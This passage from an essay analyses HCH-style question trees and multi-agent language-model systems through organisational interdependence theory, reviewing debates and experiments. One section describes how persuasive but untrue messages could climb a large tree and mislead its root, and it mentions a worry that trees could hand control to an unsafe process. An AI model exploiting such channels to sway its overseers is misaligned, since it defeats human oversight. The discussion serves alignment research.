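Organizations also have to work out which contributions made a result good or bad, a task Wentworth calls credit assignment. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives. Wentworth thinks the information credit assignment provides is at least as important as the incentives, even among people who share a goal.

A commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about what they could do, until they agreed that anyone could do as she liked if she estimated the infection risk and paid the house a fixed price for it. They all trusted each other to be honest, but the price still saved a great deal of negotiation because each person could see from it how much the risk from her plans mattered to the others.

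Coupled choices make credit hard to assign even in principle. If the organizer ends up with venue 1 on date 2, changing either the venue or the date would fix the plan. Either helper could therefore be blamed for the whole failure, and honest reporting wouldn't give each a separate score.

Judging expertise is difficult too. A parent who can't tell real knowledge of a subject from an impressive imitation probably can't tell which of her helpers can. Wentworth concludes that she can't solve this problem by delegating it.

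### Persuasive messages in a very large tree

Wentworth also expects a large tree to favour messages that spread well rather than messages that are true. Suppose a helper far down the tree ignores her question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, and adds an argument. If the argument convinces her parent, the parent passes the message up, and the next parent may do the same.

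The ten-level tree that Christiano and cousin_it discussed has a billion people on its bottom level. If one in a million of them writes such a message, there are 1,000 messages, each of which must get past eight people to reach the root. A message that each reader passes on 10% of the time has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting there, compared with 43% for one that each reader passes on 90% of the time. Nearly all such messages that reached the root would therefore be extremely persuasive, whether or not they were true, and this could happen without anyone meaning to deceive her.

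Copies could make this worse. In an office, when a flawed argument convinces one person, a colleague with a different background may see the flaw, but an argument that convinces one copy will probably convince the next. Wentworth thought copies of himself would look out for such messages, but he wasn't confident this would be enough. He said he would be a lot more optimistic if the people in the tree could test their answers by experiment.

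The root could tell everyone to ignore anything that doesn't answer the question, but a rule strict enough to stop every persuasive digression would also stop useful warnings. When a helper in weak HCH notices a link that nobody above her has noticed, such as the one between the society's meeting and its journal, she can warn them only by including something that doesn't answer her question.

### When the answer to a laser problem is an algorithm

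Steven Byrnes, a physicist who has worked on many engineering teams, gives the clearest description of reciprocal interdependence in this debate, though he doesn't use the term. He accepts that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. He says this is because "all abstractions are leaky", meaning that a simplified description of one part leaves out details that matter elsewhere. He would expect the project to collapse if 100 people replaced the ten and each had a tenth of the time.

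At his last job, Byrnes often worked on the algorithms, the laser specifications, the programmable chips and the users' requirements of the same project. He wasn't the best person for each of these tasks, but sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away once somebody realized the users needed something slightly different. He thinks such work is very hard unless one person has a large amount of the relevant knowledge.

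Suppose a parent asks for a laser that hardly drifts, because the current algorithm requires one. Her helper finds a suitable model for $50,000. A $5,000 laser would do if somebody spent $10,000 on an algorithm that tolerates drift, but the parent never learns this. The laser meets the specification and works with the algorithm, so the design passes every check. Like the organizer's plan worth 6, it is consistent but much worse than it could be.

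A plain tree could catch this if helpers also reported what each requirement cost. "Allowing more drift would save $45,000" is short enough for any workspace, and it would give the parent a reason to ask about other algorithms. Prices served the same purpose in the shared house. But this works only for stated requirements. If the laser also warms a nearby sensor that the question didn't mention, the helper has no reason to report the problem.

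Byrnes also compares a helper in factored cognition to someone who comes to a meeting, presents a report and leaves. If a later remark would have reminded her of something important, she is no longer there to mention it. Strong HCH lets a parent go back to the helper, but the parent has to realize that the helper might have something to add.

Byrnes's evidence comes from his memories of teams of specialists, who differ in ways that copies don't. Copies of Byrnes would all start with his knowledge of lasers and algorithms, so they would need less explanation from each other. But the copy who chose the algorithm wouldn't know what another copy had just learned about the price of this particular laser.

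### Shared goals and free labour

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI alignment discussions, thought Wentworth was too quick to generalize from existing organizations. He argued that economic theories of why firms exist and where markets waste resources all assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in these theories would disappear, and it would be puzzling why people form large hierarchical firms instead of working for each other as independent contractors. Dai added that labour-intensive work needn't be a problem for HCH, which in theory has "an infinite tree of free labor". He was sceptical of HCH himself, but wanted to know why shared goals and free labour wouldn't be enough.

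Wentworth answered that some human organizations already come close to having shared goals. Most of the start-ups where he had worked had about 20 people, who generally weren't competing for credit, but still had plenty of coordination problems. He also thought that people distort some information by reflex. They tend to hold back evidence against their own answers and blame mistakes on somebody else's part of the work, and copies of them would too.

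The start-ups are a counterexample to the idea that coordination problems come only from conflicting interests. They don't affect the point about labour, because start-ups have to pay their staff. One commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A hundred people would then work only ten times as fast as one, an inefficiency that no company would want to pay for but that could be acceptable in HCH.

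Joe Collman, another commenter, suggested that HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort making its answers robust. Many teams could try different approaches and criticize each other's work, as scientists do. If each team had an independent 30% chance of noticing a link between two subquestions, all ten of ten teams would miss it less than 3% of the time. But teams of copies aren't independent. If noticing the link takes knowledge the original person lacks, and no team thinks to look for that knowledge, all ten will miss the link.

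Wentworth replied to Collman that if a tree overlooks something, users who don't already know what to look for can't discover the omission by watching the tree work. Collman would have the person at the root send her question unchanged to several teams, so that a bad first split couldn't ruin everything. Wentworth objected that the written question is already an imperfect version of what she wants. Software engineers often receive a detailed explanation of a whole problem and still build the wrong thing.

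An unlimited supply of copies helps with subquestions that depend on each other when the parent knows about the link, because she can ask for as many conditional answers as she likes, but it doesn't give her more time to read them. In real systems, each call also uses compute. Collman found the comparison with bureaucracies more reasonable for iterated distillation and amplification than for HCH itself.

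### One manual for every node

Rohin Shah thought that copies would have another advantage because they could be prepared much more thoroughly. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, but if one model runs at every node, its developers need to prepare it only once. Suppose a procedure takes 40 hours to learn. Teaching it to a single model would take 40 hours. Teaching it separately to 10,101 people, the number in Ought's two-level scheme, would take about 404,000 hours, for a job that contains only 2,500 hours of work.

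Wentworth accepted this argument. He added that if HCH would work better than existing institutions because of shared procedures, those procedures should be central to the proposals, and researchers should be testing them with people. Some evidence comes from language models, since hints on how to split a problem greatly improved the recursive system that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested.

Wentworth was less impressed by Shah's argument from size. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 iterations of amplification approximate a tree of 2^100 agents, or about 10^30. Shah expected such a tree to have strategies that no human organization could use. Wentworth said that bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone who expects this trend to reverse at enormous sizes needs a reason. Shah agreed that size helps only if larger groups of copies already do at least slightly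 better than smaller ones, which he expected because of the copies' other advantages.

Shah and Wentworth also imagined groups of themselves. Shah thought a group of Shahs would do much better than one, provided they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth expected a small team of Wentworths to do well too, but thought most of them would politely refuse to work in HCH. Given more freedom, he expected them to form small teams that worked in person, with forums and rewards for solving problems. Both groups would succeed partly because their members could talk to each other, whereas in weak HCH somebody has to write the procedure for them beforehand.

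The alignment researcher William Saunders has described what this preparation might look like. People often picture a node as Bob, a worker hired on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who answers questions using his own good sense. In Saunders's second version, a team of AI safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions. For each one, they specify the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the answers, and the resulting lookup table replaces Bob. In the third version, Bob returns and follows rules he has studied in a manual written by Alice's team, so the team doesn't have to write a table too large to finish.

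Saunders was mainly concerned with safety. He found it hard to trust that a tree of unprepared Bobs wouldn't hand control to some unsafe process, a worry close to Yudkowsky's. But a manual also helps with coordination. It is a form of standardization, which Thompson considered sufficient only for pooled interdependence.

The manual can do more than Thompson's rules because it can include instructions for asking and answering questions, such as "If the best answer depends on a choice your question leaves open, give an answer for each likely option and say how good it is." A helper asked "Which date is best?" would return a date for each likely venue, even if her parent had overlooked the link. She would have to realize that the venue matters, but she wouldn't need to know which one the other helper had chosen.

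People writing a manual can foresee that dates often depend on venues, but not that a trade fair has booked the harbour hall in June. Replying to Saunders, Dai objected more broadly that if Bob only follows the manual, the researchers once again have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. Christiano's approach was appealing partly because it might avoid this. Saunders partly agreed, but said that Bob could still correct some mistakes himself, such as a typing error in a question.

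### What one copy can predict about another

Rules like these are useful partly because they let people predict what others will do. In *Organization design*, Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen call the need for such predictions "epistemic interdependence". They were writing about firms, four years before Christiano named HCH, so applying the idea to copies is an extrapolation.

Copies should be unusually good at predicting each other. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan describe a difficulty that ordinary people face when each person's action depends on what they expect the other to do. Many accounts of how people understand each other become circular here. Two copies can avoid this circularity by using the same default.

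Suppose both of the organizer's good plans are worth 10, and each helper sees the whole table. Each can pick the plan listed first and expect her copy to do the same, so the venue and the date will match. If each helper independently has a 95% chance of picking the first plan, the venue and the date match 90.5% of the time. If each chooses at random, they match half the time.

This works because both copies have the same information. A helper's answer depends on how she thinks and on what she has read, and a copy shares only the first. If the date helper reads the speakers' calendars and finds that most speakers are free in June, the venue helper can't work this out by imagining herself in the date helper's place. She could ask somebody to read the calendars, or even ask a new helper the date helper's question. But in a context-free tree, she can't tell from her own question that anybody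 is choosing a date.

### Which failures would remain

Copies would have few conflicting interests, so a tree of them would largely avoid office politics and the deliberate distortion of credit. Dai is right that this removes a large source of waste, and Shah is right that copies can use better procedures than any company. For example, a shared standard would have given the army and the marines in Grenada compatible radios.

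Misunderstandings would be rarer between copies than between people, but they wouldn't disappear. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* describes a designer and an engineer who argued for half an hour about putting something "at the top" of a web page. The engineer's software built pages from the top down, so the addition would push everything else down. The designer's software built them from the bottom up, so everything else would stay in place. Two copies would start with the same idea of what "at the top" means, but they could come to use the phrase differently after working with different software.

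The dealership would hardly improve if copies of one person filled every job. The copies would trust each other and use the same names for the cars, but the one who answered the phone still wouldn't know which cars another had advertised that morning. Coupled subquestions are hard for a plain tree for the same reasons, which don't depend on anyone's motives. Each copy has limited context, and the information it needs may be in another branch.

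## Does interdependence theory predict where question trees fail?

If Thompson's scheme applies to context-free trees, someone who knows how the parts of a task depend on each other should be able to predict how well a tree will handle the task. His three types of interdependence lead to three predictions.

Pooled tasks should gain from splitting, because many helpers can work on short questions at once and a mistake spoils only one part. If each answer is right 95% of the time, a tree with ten pooled questions gets 9.5 of them right on average.

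Sequential tasks should work, but later helpers have to wait for earlier ones and inherit their mistakes. In a chain of ten steps, each with the same 95% accuracy, the final answer is right only about 60% of the time, because all ten steps must be right.

Reciprocal tasks should fail unless the parent merges the coupled questions, asks for conditional answers or repeats the questions in rounds.

No published work appears to apply Thompson's types to HCH, so these predictions extrapolate from firms to trees. Some researchers have applied the types to AI agents. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) gives AI workers different kinds of manager for pooled and sequential work, but it covers only those two types.

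In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) gave groups of three to five model agents ten business tasks, covering pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. In the uncoordinated condition, each agent saw only its own part of the task (plus the previous stage's output if the task was sequential), and a program joined the outputs. Ju ran every task ten times with each of three models. The pooled tasks almost always produced a valid result, the sequential ones did so 60% to 100% of the time, and the reciprocal ones never did in 120 runs. An orchestrator that planned the work and reconciled the outputs fixed much of this, but coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens.

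This apparently perfect score is limited evidence for the theory because all four reciprocal tasks involved a shared limit, such as a $50 million budget for five divisions. Each agent proposed an amount for its own division, and the proposals always added up to more than the budget. In a plain tree, a parent reads the five proposals and can cut them, which is roughly what the orchestrator did. Ju's result therefore shows what happens when nobody combines the answers, a problem that a context-free tree needn't have.

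Ju also argues that the reciprocal type is too broad, because correctness depends on whether new information can force someone to withdraw an earlier answer. Picking June for the conference rules out the harbour hall, but a clue in one of the historian's letters might only narrow the other letter's date from "before 1850" to "before 1840".

### Sorting a task before splitting it

To test a prediction, someone has to classify the task before running it. Engineers can use the design structure matrix, which Donald Steward introduced in 1981. They list the subquestions and mark, for each one, which other answers it needs. Suppose an organizer has six:

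| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: What is the budget? | | | | | | |
| B: How many guests? | × | | | | | |
| C: Which venue? | | × | | × | | |
| D: Which date? | | | × | | | |
| E: Which trains for the speakers? | | | | × | | |
| F: Which gifts for the speakers? | × | | | | | |

Each mark is an arrow from the answer to the question that uses it:

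```
A ──> B ──> C <──> D ──> E
└───> F
```

The row for A is empty, so the organizer can settle the budget first. B and F need only A, so two helpers can then answer them at the same time. C and D come next, but they form a loop because each needs the other's answer, so she treats them as one question. E comes last.

Only two of the six questions, the venue and the date, are coupled. If every question has three options, there are 729 complete plans, but working in this order takes 21 comparisons, nine of them for the coupled pair. The matrix also shows that the root shouldn't give A, B and C to one child and D, E and F to another, because the only loop would then run through the root.

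The marks should record links between choices, not clues about facts like those in the historian's letters.

The organizer also has to know the arrows before the work starts. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, faced this problem with a similar graph that links each step an agent takes to the earlier steps it relies on. They look for bridges, links whose removal would cut the graph in two, and recommend calling a subagent only at those points. But the full graph exists only after the agent has finished, so their system has to predict the bridges while the agent is still working.

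### What newer experiments add

Most benchmarks for AI agents can't test the third prediction. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 tasks from each of three popular benchmarks. In two of them, 98% of the sampled tasks were single jobs or mostly serial ones. In the other, only 22% clearly had branches that depended on each other. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks claimed to cover at least one of six organizational conditions, including interdependence.

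The prediction about sequential work has better evidence. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents coding projects with 20 subtasks each. In one version 18 subtasks were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on one another in sequence. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, s agents can speed it up by at most

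1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

For five agents and the shares in the experiment (0.9, 0.5 and 0.2), the speed-up limits are about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. The measured speed-ups followed the same order. On the serial version, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

Teams did worse when agents chose their own subtasks and discussed them. The median self-organizing team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, while teams with assigned subtasks reached 1.36 times. The self-organizing teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. This fits Thompson's view that a plan is enough for sequential work, but none of the projects contained a loop.

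Yuan and colleagues compared one agent with three existing methods for dividing work, using two models. On two benchmarks they call tightly coupled (command-line tasks and writing whole code repositories), the single agent won all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. On two others (research reports and everyday tasks), dividing the work won nine of 12. These results only appear to support the third prediction, because every arrow in their graphs points forward in time, so the graphs contain no loops either. The "tightly coupled" tasks have many sequential links, and Thompson's types give no reason to treat many links differently from a few.

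*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) provides the best test of rounds. Three agents each planned routes for three robots on a shared floor. The agents separately proposed changes to the current plan, and a coordinator checked the proposals and accepted changes that improved it. When the agents were also told about collisions with each other's robots, they found a collision-free plan in every run, and their plans were better than those of one agent in charge of all the robots. Without that information, they rarely avoided collisions.

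The routes depend on each other, the agents didn't need to talk, and the coordinator did a job that a parent can do in a plain tree. So the result supports the third prediction and makes it more specific. A parent who only rejects a bad combination may not get a better one next time, so she has to tell each helper what its answer clashed with.

Ilin and Richtárik's guarantee that a team approaches the best solution doesn't cover cases where two agents must change their parts at once, like the organizer's plan worth 6. Rice and colleagues note that in 1976 organization theorists added a fourth type, "team" interdependence, for people who work jointly and simultaneously. Team interdependence may describe these cases better than Thompson's reciprocal type.

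### Scoring the predictions

| Study | Dependence | Result | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relay | Sequential, with revisions | 4 of 40 puzzles solved | Cannot tell: no solo control |
| Mosaic | Pooled and sequential | At least six times slower than one person | Does not fit, though people were still learning |
| Album reviews | Sequential | One tree unfinished after 195 assignments | Cannot tell |
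| Film reviews | Mostly pooled | Subclaims raised accuracy from 65% to 69% | Cannot tell: difference too small |
| Microtask programming | Mostly pooled, with fixed interfaces | Seven people did 5.76 times one person's work | Fits |
| Crowd web projects | Probably reciprocal | Workflows hindered changes of plan | Fits, but only six teams |
| Factored decomposition | Sequential | Isolation cost 3.8 points | Cannot tell: context was missing |
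| Recursive models, long lists | Pooled | Sub-calls helped GPT-5, but deep trees hurt Qwen3-Coder | Fits in part |
| Recursive models, LongCoT-mini | Sequential | Better in every area with hints | Fits |
| MAKER | Sequential | A million moves without an error | Fits in part: voting stopped errors from spreading |
| Search for security flaws | Pooled | A forum didn't lower the cost per flaw | Fits |
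| Fantasy games | Reciprocal | Poor under all three sets of instructions | Cannot tell: no single agent |
| Shared budgets and food orders | Reciprocal | One agent beat several | Fits, but loyalties were divided |
| Fermat proof, 1,000 agents | Sequential, with fixed milestones | Complete proof | Fits |
| Ju | All three | Isolated agents never passed reciprocal tasks | Fits, but nobody combined the answers |
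| Mieczkowski and colleagues | Pooled to sequential | Speed-up fell as chains grew | Fits |
| Yuan and colleagues | Sequential, with few or many links | Splitting hurt when there were many links | Fits in part: the types don't explain the difference |
| Ilin and Richtárik | Reciprocal | Rounds worked if agents learned of clashes | Fits |
| Chen and colleagues | Mixed | No system completed more than 3 of 48 tasks | Cannot tell |

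The theory does fairly well on pooled and sequential work, where its predictions are also the least surprising. For reciprocal work, only Ilin and Richtárik compared the same team with and without a remedy that a plain tree could use. The scoring is also biased toward the theory, because anyone who has read the third column can choose a type for the second column that fits it.

### How much does one link count?

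Thompson's scale ranks the three types of interdependence but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, quote a question from McCann and Galbraith: "are three pooled interdependencies greater or less than one reciprocal interdependency?" Similarly, the ranking can't show whether a split with one loop is better or worse than a split with ten long chains.

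Victor and Blackburn proposed an index instead. They divide what happens to a unit into three effects: the effect of its own action (R), the effect of the other unit's action (F), and the effect of how well the two actions match (B). The unit's dependence is

(F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²),

which runs from 0 to 1. In the organizer's original table, with plans worth 10, 0, 0 and 6, choosing venue 1 adds 2 on average, choosing date 1 adds 2, and a matching pair adds 8. For the venue helper, the index is 68/72, or about 0.94.

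If the mismatched plans were worth 9 instead of 0, and the second-best plan 9.5 instead of 6, the choices would still depend on each other and the index would still be about 0.91. But two isolated helpers could lose at most 1 point out of 10, instead of all 10. The index measures how much of the variation in a helper's results lies outside her control. It doesn't measure how much a parent would lose by ignoring that dependence, which is what a parent with a limited budget needs to know.

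That loss doesn't follow Thompson's ranking. A printer who needs the date before printing 5,000 programmes depends on the date question only sequentially, but ignoring that link could ruin the whole order. Strength also matters among reciprocal links, since rounds worked for the vehicle's frame and engine only when the two influenced each other weakly.

Herbert Simon had a useful idea for this in 1962, five years before Thompson's book. He called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are strong and the links between parts are weak. One of his examples was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out quickly among the cubicles of one room and only slowly between rooms. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature a few minutes ahead can ignore the other rooms, and someone predicting it further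 ahead needs only their average temperatures.

A question tree could use the same approach. The parent would put strongly linked choices in one node, ignore the weak links between nodes at first, and then pass on only summaries for a round or two. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) does something similar for coding agents. It builds a weighted graph of the subtasks and divides them into groups to balance time spent working in isolation against the overhead of communicating between groups.

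Near-decomposability predicts that a tree can handle many loops if they are weak, or if each strong loop stays inside a single node. It also explains the results of Yuan and colleagues better than Thompson's types do, because many forward links can make two parts hard to separate even without a loop.

### The same task can change type

Ju checked how much the labels depended on the way a task was divided. Three of ten business tasks switched between needing coordination and not needing it when Ju described them in another reasonable way. For example, an investment budget needs coordination if all divisions draw on one pool, but not if each division gets a fixed amount in advance, though that amount may be too large for one division and too small for another. A product review needs coordination if later reviewers can reject earlier specifications.

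Definitions of pooled interdependence also differ. Victor and Blackburn define it as having no work flow between units. Under that definition, divisions that share a budget but exchange nothing would be pooled, and Ju's failures on budget tasks would count against the theory. Testing whether one choice changes the best value of another avoids this confusion, because once the budget limit binds, the best amount for one division depends on how much the others take.

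Dividing the work more finely may also remove a loop. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes two agents that each need an intermediate result from the other. The work forms a loop if it is treated as two tasks. But if each agent can calculate its own intermediate result first, there are four tasks. The two calculations need nothing from the other agent, and the two final answers need both results. A parent could ask for the calculations and then the final answers, without any mutual adjustment.

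When a tree fails, a defender of the theory can blame reciprocal interdependence and a critic can blame a bad split, and both may be right. Staudenmayer studied six large software projects at Microsoft and Lucent and found that teams on the most successful ones designed the pattern of interdependence rather than taking it as given, making early decisions that simplified later coordination. The theory's predictions are more credible if someone draws the matrix and tries several splits before the tree runs. They should predict failure only for loops that remain in every split.

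### Other reasons for failure

A tree can also fail because its helpers lack facts, errors build up along a chain, or the workers aren't good enough. Each explanation implies a different remedy.

| Explanation | What should help |
| --- | --- |
| Missing context | More facts in each question |
| Accumulated errors | Shorter chains, or checks and votes at each step |
| Weak workers | A better person or model at each node |
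| Coupled choices | Merged questions, conditional answers or rounds |

Splitting a question can reduce one source of error while increasing another. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates three sources of loss on long texts: links between the pieces, confusion caused by the length of the input, and mistakes in combining the answers. Splitting breaks the links but reduces the confusion. If confusion grows fast enough with length, a weaker model that reads in pieces can beat a stronger one that reads everything at once. A tree may therefore score better than a single node and still lose accuracy because its subquestions depend on each other.

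Errors also build up when subtasks have a clear order. *MemoryArena* (2026) gives agents chains of dependent subtasks and measures their success rate at each depth. In its web searches, agents that kept the whole history in context got worse faster with depth than agents that looked up earlier results when they needed them, so a looser link to earlier work can be an advantage.

Chen and colleagues built 48 business and software tasks, each with several substantial branches, and examined how one team, Meta-Team, handled the links between branches in some of the business tasks. Meta-Team satisfied 35.6% of these links. Another 8.9% failed because the results on the two sides were inconsistent, and 55.6% failed because at least one of the results didn't exist. Most of the failures therefore came from unfinished work, which points to weak workers more than to coupling. The tasks were hard even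 for a single agent with everything in one context, which completed at most three of the 48.

But one case that looked like a failure to coordinate involved a sequential link. Another team had to allocate places at a market and inspect them. The workers' allocations were consistent with each other, and so were their inspections, yet 39 of the 48 inspections disagreed with the allocations they were supposed to follow. The inspections depended on the allocations and not the reverse, so passing on the right list would have fixed the problem.

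### An experiment that varies only the loops

To separate coupling from the other explanations, an experiment needs tasks that are equally large and equally difficult and differ only in whether they contain loops. One way to make them is to rearrange the same scores. Suppose a plan consists of many pairs of choices, each between two venues and two dates:

| Plan | Pooled | Sequential | Coupled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
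| Venue 1, date 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Venue 1, date 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Venue 2, date 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Venue 2, date 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Each version assigns the scores 10, 8, 3 and 0 to the four plans in a different order. In the pooled version, venue 1 is better on both dates and date 1 is better at both venues. Swapping the 3 and the 0 makes the best date depend on the venue. Then swapping the 8 and the 3 makes the best venue also depend on the date. Picking the best plan is equally easy in every version for a node that sees all four, and a random plan scores 5.25 on average.

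In the isolated condition, each helper would see only the average score of each of her own options. The venue helper would always choose venue 1. The date helper would choose date 1 in the pooled version. In the other two she would see the same averages, 5 for date 1 and 5.5 for date 2, and choose date 2. If the helpers make no mistakes, the scores should be:

| How the parent asks | Pooled | Sequential | Coupled |
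| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One node sees everything | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both questions at once | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| One question, then the other | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Conditional answers | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The 9 is an average. The experimenters would swap the roles of venue and date in half of the coupled pairs, so that settling the venue first leads to 10 in one half and 8 in the other.

To test whether the helpers failed only because they hadn't seen the whole table, a second condition would show it to both of them and change the 8 to a 10, so that two plans are equally good. In the pooled and sequential versions, venue 1 is then worth 10 on either date, and the helpers can't go wrong. In the coupled version, they still have to pick the same plan. If each chooses at random between the two good ones, the average falls to 5.75, even though both have all the facts. The experimenters would have to list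 the options in a different order for each helper, because otherwise copies could succeed by both taking the first good plan.

The remaining explanations are easier to rule out. No chain is longer than two steps, so errors have little room to build up. A program can grade each answer against the question its helper received, so weak helpers would produce answers graded as wrong, not correct answers that don't fit together. Repeating the test with a better model should reduce the wrong answers but not the mismatches.

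Existing studies suggest other controls. Mieczkowski and colleagues kept the number of subtasks at 20 while varying the dependencies, and their projects could be extended with loops. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* includes agents with self-contained tasks alongside the interdependent pair. Mixing pooled and coupled pairs in one plan would similarly expose both to the same software faults. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) keeps total model capacity fixed as the number of agents changes. Similarly, every format here should get the same total number of tokens.

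If isolated helpers lost as much on pooled pairs as on coupled ones, Thompson's types would add nothing to the simpler explanations. The experimenters could also vary the scores to see whether a weak loop causes a smaller loss than a strong sequential link, as near-decomposability implies. In a harder version, they wouldn't tell the parent which pairs were coupled, so she would have to draw the matrix herself. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the loss comes from links she didn't notice.
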